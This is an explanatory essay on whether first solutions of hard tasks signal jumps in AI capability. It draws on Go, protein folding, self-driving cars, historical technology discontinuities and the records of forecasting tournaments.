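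The trend in computing power supported the same conclusion. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) discusses an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from six years earlier. The computation used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months. However, AlphaGo Zero may have used more computation than expected from the trend, and the trend can't be used to predict which game or task the next large experiment will be about.

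AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, from before 1987 until 2017. It does not test whether AlphaGo was a jump. Chess took about as long, if we count from Mac Hack's first tournament in 1967 to Kasparov's defeat in 1997. The two games differ much more in how quickly programs covered the last part of the range.

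Grace chooses 2017 because winning a short match doesn't prove that the winner is the better player. She argues from AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie. If that earlier version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half of its games against him. The Elo formula gives the same answer, because a player expected to score 11% is about 360 points behind, which matches AlphaGo Zero's lead over the earlier version.

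### Why the lags were so different

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First tournament win over a grandmaster, or match win over a professional without a handicap | November 1988 | October 2015 |
| First match win over a champion or leading player | May 1997 | March 2016 |
| Last known human win, against a top chess program or in AlphaGo's official games | November 2005 | March 2016 |

The first two events were eight and a half years apart in chess and five months apart in Go. A forecaster who applied the chess lag to Go would have expected a program to beat a player like Lee in 2024.

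The lag depends on the rating gap between the two human opponents and on how fast the program is improving, and a first win doesn't show either. Go programs could improve very quickly once DeepMind trained them on large amounts of hardware. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, was stronger than the AlphaGo of that May by a margin that chess programs would have needed about six years to gain at their 1970s pace. Rating points in the two games aren't strictly comparable, because a rating only measures strength relative to other players in the same pool, but the difference in pace is too large for this to explain.

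Developers also choose when to play, so the dates of these contests partly reflect when a company was confident of a good result and wanted the publicity. Google had tested AlphaGo extensively before it invited Fan Hui, and IBM declined Kasparov's request for another match after 1997 and dismantled Deep Blue. Waiting until a program is much stronger than its opponent leads to a later first win and a shorter lag than entering every tournament, as Mac Hack's team did.

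Two games are also too few to estimate a typical lag, and, as with mathematics, researchers study both because machines eventually succeeded. Chess and Go also help both developers and forecasters because the rules are fixed, a program can play millions of games against itself, and human opponents of every strength are available for comparison. For a task without these features, reliable performance could follow a first success within months, after decades, or not at all.

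## Protein folding, self-driving cars and how often technologies jump

Predicting a protein's shape involves no opponents or self-play, but researchers have tested it publicly every two years since 1994, long enough to compare isolated successes with average scores. Self-driving cars are the contrary case, because vehicles first finished a hard desert course in 2005 but the public couldn't hail a driverless taxi until 2020. A survey of technologies from pyramids to missiles gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps.

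### A blind test for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Reading the sequence is easy, but finding the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. In 1994, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to test whether computers could predict the shape from the sequence, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*.

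CASP's organisers send out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet released, or are about to solve. Research groups typically have three weeks to return predictions (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*), which independent assessors then compare with the real structures. More than 100 groups take part in a round. Because the organisers pick the targets in advance and score the failures too, CASP avoids most of the problems with announced first solves.

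Its main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and compare the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the score as the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If the percentages are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the score is 60. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as an experimental structure. GDT_TS gives credit for partial progress, unlike the pass-or-fail grading of a proof.

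Some targets resemble a protein whose structure is already known, and predictors can use that structure as a template. They did this quite well even in the first rounds, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. *Free-modelling* targets have no such template, and early predictions of them were very poor.

### Two early successes, ten years apart

In 2004, at CASP6, David Baker's laboratory predicted the structure of a free-modelling target of about 70 residues to within roughly 1.6 Å, close to atomic accuracy. The problem was not solved for another sixteen years, so this early success did not show that a solution was near. In 2014, predictions made without a template could be accurate only for proteins of under 100 residues, and even those were often badly wrong. By CASP11, held that year, results had largely stopped improving.

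In that round, Baker's group predicted the structure of a much larger protein, the 256-residue target T0806. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* (Ovchinnikov, Kinch and colleagues, 2015) reports an error of 3.6 Å, which is a kind of average distance between predicted and true positions. The group also predicted the structure of a 108-residue target with an error of 4.2 Å. In twenty years of CASP, no prediction made without a template for a protein of more than 100 residues had been nearly as accurate.

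The method used *co-evolution*. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing thousands of related sequences shows which pairs change together and so are probably in contact. The group added these likely contacts to Rosetta, a program that searches for low-energy shapes. Without them, Rosetta's calculations didn't converge on a structure.

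Because the researchers knew why the method worked, they knew where else to try it. It needed a large family of related proteins, preferably with at least four times as many known sequences as the protein had residues. Ovchinnikov and colleagues applied it to 121 such families with no known structure, and the calculations converged for 58. They also tested it on 13 membrane proteins whose structures had recently become available. The calculations converged for 11, and the well-determined parts of those models had errors of about 4 Å or less. The success on T0806 was therefore good evidence that the method would work on similar proteins, but little evidence that it would work on proteins with few known relatives.

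The average prediction in 2014 looked much worse than the best ones. A group at University College London had its own success with T0836, a membrane protein. According to *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning*, 44% of the highest-confidence contact predictions from the group's program, MetaPSICOV, were correct. When *EPSILON-CP* later tested MetaPSICOV on 21 hard free-modelling targets from the same round, the average was 28%.

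### From CASP12 to AlphaFold 2

Averages began to move in 2016, and they moved quickly. The following figures, from CASP's organisers and Google's DeepMind, are for free-modelling targets:

| Round | Accuracy of the best contact predictor | Best team's median GDT_TS | Average GDT_TS of the best model for each target, from any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP11, 2014 | 27% | below about 40 | |
| CASP12, 2016 | 47% | about 40 | 52.9 |
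| CASP13, 2018 | 70% | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| CASP14, 2020 | | 87.0 | |

DeepMind first entered in 2018 with AlphaFold, which used a neural network to predict distances between residues. It won with a score of 58.9, but the next two teams also used neural networks and scored 52.5 and 52.4, so several teams shared most of the gain since 2016. Accurate predictions were also no longer isolated. AlphaFold produced good models for 24 of the 43 free-modelling targets, and the next best team did so for 14.

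AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of every other team in 2020. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the teams by TM-score, another measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 on the 23 free-modelling targets, and Baker's group averaged 0.61. On the 22 easiest targets with templates, the averages were 0.95 and 0.84. A forecaster who watched only the average over all targets would have seen a smaller advance, because the easy targets had little room for improvement.

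The last column of the table resembles an ever-solved share because it takes the best attempt anyone made at each target. On FrontierMath, that kind of figure predicted the next record fairly well. Here it was too low by 6 points for 2018 and by 21 points for 2020. Extending the nearly flat trend from before 2016 would have given a score in the low forties for 2018, more than 15 points too low. Repeating the gain of 2016 to 2018 gives about 78 for 2020, which is 9 points too low. Extrapolating from past scores was therefore less accurate than the last column for 2018 but more accurate for 2020. The differences are approximate because they compare an average with a median.

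The prediction of T0806 was the earliest useful warning, two years before the average score clearly rose and six years before AlphaFold 2. It also pointed to the right source of information, because AlphaFold 2 also relies on patterns of mutation in related sequences. But it didn't show when a jump would come, and the success in 2004 had also been impressive. A forecaster could have been much more specific after 2018, when average scores showed that the new methods worked on most targets and how fast they were improving.

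Whether AlphaFold 2 counts as a capability jump depends on which years we treat as the trend. It came about one year early relative to the pace of 2016 to 2018, but decades early relative to the pace of the decade before. Someone who had updated the trend line after each round would have been surprised in 2018 and again, though less so, in 2020.

Single-protein prediction has since come close to its limit. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found that the share of structures predicted to within 1 Å did not increase over the last three rounds. They think the predictions are approaching the accuracy of the experiments.

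### Driverless cars after the first finish

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 finalists competed for $1 million on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, none finished, and the best vehicle travelled about seven miles. The next day, the agency announced a second race.

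In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's Stanley won the $2 million prize with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA (2014) reports that 195 teams entered and 23 reached the final. In November 2007, the Urban Challenge required vehicles to merge, park and negotiate intersections in traffic. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's Boss came first in just over four hours, according to DARPA.

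A forecaster in 2007 had good reasons for optimism about self-driving cars. In under four years, vehicles had gone from all failing to finish a course to finishing a harder one. The average had also improved, since all but one of the 2005 finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004. Google started its self-driving project, later called Waymo, in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win.

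Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), puts the reduction in crashes with injuries at 82%.

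Even so, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones and one tried to pass a police traffic break. The department found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Before the pause, it had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

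### One good run and a million good miles

Only one vehicle has to finish, once, for a race to be won. If 23 vehicles each fail at random, once every 40 miles on average, any one of them has less than a 4% chance of finishing a 132-mile course, but there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The winner would still fail once every 40 miles on average, which is too often to trust it to drive across a city.

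A taxi service needs a far lower failure rate. A vehicle has an even chance of finishing 132 miles if it fails about once every 190 miles. Human drivers in the insurance institute's comparison crashed about once every 246,000 miles, 1,300 times as far. Even if developers doubled the distance between failures every year, closing that gap would take just over ten years. Reaching Waymo's rate of one crash every 780,000 miles would take twelve.

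The comparison is crude, since a vehicle can fail in a race by getting stuck, without crashing. But the pace is plausible, because Waymo reported to California that the average distance its test cars drove before a human had to take over rose from about 1,200 miles in 2015 to about 11,000 in 2018, roughly doubling each year. That record was more useful than the races for forecasting a taxi service because it measured failures and covered many miles.

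Showing that failures are rare also takes a lot of driving. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 660 miles without a failure (the combined distance of the five finishers in 2005) rule out only failure rates above about one per 220 miles. Showing that a car crashes less often than a human driver takes about 740,000 miles without a crash. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so showing the same for deaths would take about 240 million miles without one.

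Public roads also present a much wider range of conditions. A race has a fixed course on a known day, whereas a taxi can meet a closed lane, a flooded street or a police officer directing traffic by hand. A failure that happens once in 100,000 rides would have happened about 15 times in California in September. Average safety scores can miss such failures. Waymo's overall crash rate was low when the state restricted its cars, because freeway construction zones make up a small part of the miles it drives.

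Errors are easier to tolerate in protein structure prediction than in driving. A good predicted structure remains useful, much as a proof does, and researchers can check it against experiments before relying on it. A self-driving car has to succeed on every trip, with passengers inside. A first solution is therefore a better sign of early practical use when people can keep the result and check it.

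### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a reward. They then found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the length of bridges and the power of explosives.

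They measured each jump by how many years early it came. In their example, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new version reaches 800, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so it is 95 years early. They counted a jump of more than ten years as substantial and one of more than a hundred as large. They also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand out from any plausible continuation.

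Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one, but the rate was only about one jump per thousand years of each trend. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the events and what came after them. Four of them show how much the aftermath varied:

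| Event | Years of earlier progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came in 1866 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | It lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | The record speed rose by about two-thirds by 1938 |
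| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | The record temperature rose from over 90 to about 125 kelvins by 1988 |

The first telegraph cable is a clear example of a first success that wasn't reliable. It proved that a message could cross the ocean in hours instead of more than a week, but regular service took another eight years, mostly because the cable's failure made it hard to raise money.

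### What the large jumps had in common

Several technological jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further each year from 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Intercontinental missiles also had a threshold, because a rocket has to be extremely fast to reach another continent at all. So did nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

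Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in missile speed. Similarly, in the experiments on language models, a finer measure sometimes rises steadily before an all-or-nothing score jumps. In such cases, tracking the underlying trend gives more warning than waiting for the first success.

Superconductors are the best example of a small success that came just before a large jump. Theorists had thought superconduction above about 30 kelvins was impossible. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The result was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace considers it surprising mainly because of the theory. The next year, a related ceramic passed 90 kelvins. A forecaster who knew the theory would have learned more from the 1986 result than one who looked only at the temperature.

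AI Impacts also found more substantial jumps in trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The averages were 4.6 and 0.7 jumps per trend. Features may jump more because a builder can sacrifice other qualities to improve them. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was an enormous ship that never filled its cargo holds. A first solve may likewise be weak evidence of general progress if developers reached it by spending heavily on one famous task.

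Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the pace of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change came with a jump. If that pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect further rapid progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern concerns jumps in a measured trend, so it doesn't cover a first solution that hasn't yet changed any average.

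### What the base rate implies for a first solve

When jumps are rare, even a good warning sign will usually be a false alarm. Suppose the chance that the next result on some measure will be a large jump is 1.4%, as in AI Impacts' data. If a certain kind of first solve is five times as likely before a large jump as at other times, seeing one raises the chance to about 7%. If it is twenty times as likely, the chance still rises to only 22%.

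The forecast depends as much on the starting probability as on the warning sign. A forecaster who gives a smaller jump a 10% chance of happening in the coming year should raise that to about 36% after the first of these two signs. A century's worth of progress is a much stricter standard than the earlier example of a capability jump, a rise of twenty-five points in six months, and most AI benchmarks could never meet it. If a score stands at 40% and rises ten points a year, even a perfect score the following year would be only five years ahead of the trend, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts to count.

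AI Impacts' frequencies are probably too high because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats its figures as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, classified 12 of 50 technologies (24%) as having shown a big jump. Its author assumes that a third of these would meet the stricter standard of a large, robust jump, which would leave 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' share.

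Other choices lower the figures. The researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and set aside jumps where the earlier data was poor. They also averaged over long periods in which technology hardly changed, so one jump per thousand years is probably too low for a fast-moving field like AI. However, the two AI trends they studied, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no substantial jumps. Two trends are a very small sample, and the study didn't include AlphaGo, the most debated candidate.

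AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes measures that go from zero to a positive number, because any success would then be infinitely far ahead of the earlier trend. A first solve is that kind of change when measured on a single task. Forecasters can therefore use the study to estimate roughly how often broad measures jump, but not how often a first solve comes before such a jump. To estimate that, researchers would have to list first successes in many fields before checking which were followed by jumps, and count those that weren't.

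## Forecasting tournaments: accuracy, and revision after milestones

The history of technology can suggest how often jumps happen, but not whether people see them coming. Forecasting tournaments give better evidence of foresight because participants record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. When organisers repeat a question after a milestone, they can also measure how much the milestone changed the forecasts.

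### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests about world politics. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and other subjects, and 38 of these now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that came true:

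| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, though. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much. Across all questions with known outcomes, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields.

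Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend line either. To count as a leading indicator, first solves must also predict better than these formulas. The formulas were hard to beat here, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The comparison pools all subjects, so it doesn't show how well a trend line would have predicted AI scores.

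Forecasts get much better as the deadline approaches because more of the answer is already known. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict the best MATH score by 2025. Their final forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until the day it resolved, when the best scores were presumably already public.

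### One year ahead

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and five of its questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
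|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

More than a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did contain it, though the share was 70% for Cybench.

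These forecasters were unusual because half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general saw this progress coming. Within the group, though, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

A wrong starting point explains part of the Cybench miss. The survey form listed 35% as the best score, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. A forecaster who expected a gain of 27 points would have predicted 72% instead of 62% from the right starting point, halving the error. Epoch AI also found respondents who ignored the benchmark's trend, and others who thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

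The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. This was above the average score but close to the share of tasks solved at least once, which was 87% in Epoch AI's own runs. The best single score was six points lower.

The FrontierMath forecast was right about the reported score, but that score was a poor measure of ability. The best model scored 40.7% on the whole set. If models never got credit for the faulty problems found by the June 2026 audit, it solved about 71% of the sound ones. A forecaster who correctly judged how good models would become at this kind of mathematics, but assumed the answer key was right, would have looked much too optimistic.

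### Did milestones surprise forecasters more than averages?

The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts gave the three benchmark scores an average probability of 30% and the Olympiad result 8.6%. Superforecasters gave them 12% and 2.3%.

However, this is only one milestone, and even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in twelve events rated at 8.6% will happen. A fair comparison would also include milestones that forecasters expected but that didn't happen. The four AI results also aren't independent, because if models improved faster than people expected in 2022, all four forecasts would be too low.

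The 2025 survey asked respondents to estimate the chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of the risk from its models in several areas during the year. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened.

These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Without the weapons question, the average improves to 0.14. OpenAI changed its assessment system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to leave that question unresolved. A company's own risk rating is also a different kind of milestone from a solved problem, because the company decides when to change it.

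Only a handful of AI milestones in the tournaments have resolved so far, too few to show whether forecasters predict milestones less accurately than averages. For example, suppose forecasters give each milestone a 10% chance, while the true rate is 30%. With 25 independent milestones, there is about an 80% chance that six or more happen, which would be enough to show that the forecasts were too low.

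A well-known pair of forecasts about the Olympiad has the same limitation. In late 2021 and early 2022, Paul Christiano, who expected AI to progress smoothly, gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave it more than 16%. Both thought it unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a ratio of at least two to one. If someone had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI in general, and judged the dispute by this forecast alone, a ratio of two would raise their probability that Yudkowsky was right from 50% to 67%.

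Even that may be too much, because their dispute was largely about whether progress would be abrupt, while the Olympiad forecast was about how soon one result would come. Epoch AI judged that the 2025 Olympiad medals reflected better reliability on problems of familiar difficulty. That is closer to the smooth progress Christiano expected, though it came faster than he expected.

### The announcement of o3 in the middle of a survey

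About three weeks into the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The previous best score was 2%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 passed it a year early.

Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the final result and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it, so the median rose from roughly 11% to roughly 51%. The median for the whole survey, 40%, was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts that were far too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high.

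The best score had risen by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40. The larger rise in the forecast is reasonable if respondents inferred faster progress as well as a higher starting point. Forecasts for RE-Bench also tended to be higher after the announcement, although the best score on that benchmark had hardly changed. Respondents apparently treated o3 as evidence about AI research skills as well as mathematics.

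But the answers being compared came from different people. In total, 353 people answered the FrontierMath question. Binksmith and colleagues recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and personal contacts. Several well-known researchers also shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in followers with similar views. People who heard about the survey late, or became interested in it because of o3, may have expected faster progress anyway.

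The organisers also updated the reference scores on the form several weeks after the survey opened, so many late respondents would have seen a higher number just before they gave their own. Some of the shift could come from that number rather than from a considered change of mind.

The announcement also can't be used to separate the effect of first solves from the effect of a higher average score. Earlier models had scored 2% at best, so most of the problems o3 solved were probably first solves, but the average also rose sharply at the same time. Testing the effect of first solves alone would require news of a newly solved problem in a week when average scores stayed the same.

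Some of the figures that people reacted to were weaker than they looked. OpenAI had measured the FrontierMath score itself, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's later tests. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts at each task. A respondent who took it as an average score would have forecast from too high a starting point, and the median forecast for that benchmark was too high.

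Epoch AI's reviewer admits overreacting to o3. In May 2025, the reviewer expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, partly because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, which models looked likely to master. The faulty problems found in the audit may have capped scores at about 57%, so the forecast now looks less like an overreaction.

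### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids one weakness of the o3 comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

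In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the first such solution, the Navier–Stokes proof, on 8 September 2026, about a year after the panel's forecasts. The panel clearly didn't expect a solution so soon. Its 20% forecast, spread evenly over the years to 2030, implies about a 4% chance per year. The solution alone doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong.

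The result also surprised OpenAI's staff. The researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" of the six open problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

The low figure for 2030 may partly reflect the resolution rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The solution must first be published, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a proof checked in Lean, but the two-year wait still rules out acceptance before the end of 2027. Mayland notes that the institute took seven years to recognise the only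 earlier solution, and the same delay would push this one past 2030. A panellist who fully expected a proof in 2026 could therefore still have given a low probability for 2030.

Mayland, an experienced forecaster, gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He relied most on a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. He also considered how long the problems had stood (about a century on average, with one of the seven solved) and the chance that tasks humans find very hard are easier for machines. When asked whether mathematics benchmark scores were a useful guide, he said he didn't know.

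Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although another company reached the milestone first. A developer's statement can reflect unpublished results, so it may include information missing from both first solves and public averages. It can also be advertising, and Mayland said that much of his forecast depended on how seriously he took it.

This panel was too cautious about an average score as well as about milestones. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90%. The best score was 87% by June 2026, although corrections to the faulty problems accounted for some of the rise.

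### What nine months changed

The panel's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panellists had to say how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of people who took part both times:

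| Group | First round, mid-2025 | Eighth round, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved the most and nearly caught up with the experts. But about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

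During those nine months, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose sharply and GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem from Epoch AI's list, so the change can't be attributed to either kind of evidence alone. The round closed nine days before OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so its answers can't reflect panellists' reactions to the famous problems that AI solved in the summer and autumn.

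Forecasts of a measured average soon looked out of date. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth round opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

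Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists how the panel would describe the situation in 2030. The two can differ, because a person might expect rapid progress but doubt that the other panellists would agree it had happened. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising the text.

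### Olympiad forecasts after news

The Olympiad has the longest public record of forecasts on a single AI milestone. The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had 284 forecasters by February 2025, when the median date was 7 April 2026. By early July, the median had moved to 21 June 2026. Later that month, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, and in September Metaculus showed a date of 28 August 2026.

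So forecasters pushed the expected date back by about ten weeks after AI had reached the standard. Only open-source systems count for the question, and neither company had released its model. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so when the 2025 contest passed without an open-source winner, the next normal opportunity was in July 2026. Forecasters apparently gave more weight to this delay than to the news that the task was possible.

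Forecasters came closer on a related question. In early July 2025, their median date for a publicly available language model to win a gold medal was 10 January 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). Models achieved gold-level results within weeks, but again the public couldn't use them.

An earlier rise in average scores had not moved the forecast much. In 2022, scores on MATH were far higher than forecasters had predicted a year before. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that Metaculus's date for an Olympiad gold medal "did not shift very much", and wondered whether too few people were updating their forecasts. If so, the small shift reflects low participation more than forecasters' beliefs.

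News of a near miss had a larger effect on a prediction market. Notes on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* record rises of 20% and 30% around reports that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level. Forecasters could easily see how a silver-level result bore on the chance of gold because both are on the same scale. Open mathematical problems have no such scale, so forecasters have to guess how far one solution is from the next.

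### Why individual forecasters changed their minds

People who explain their revisions in public show more clearly what persuaded them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. At the time, the best model managed five-hour tasks. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by year's end, but she predicted a little more because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

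Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. To reach 100 hours in the remaining ten months, that figure would have to double roughly every three months.

Her main reason was a measured rate, but the measurement had become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. So she also looked at which tasks the model could solve. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She added examples from outside the test, such as AI agents writing a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

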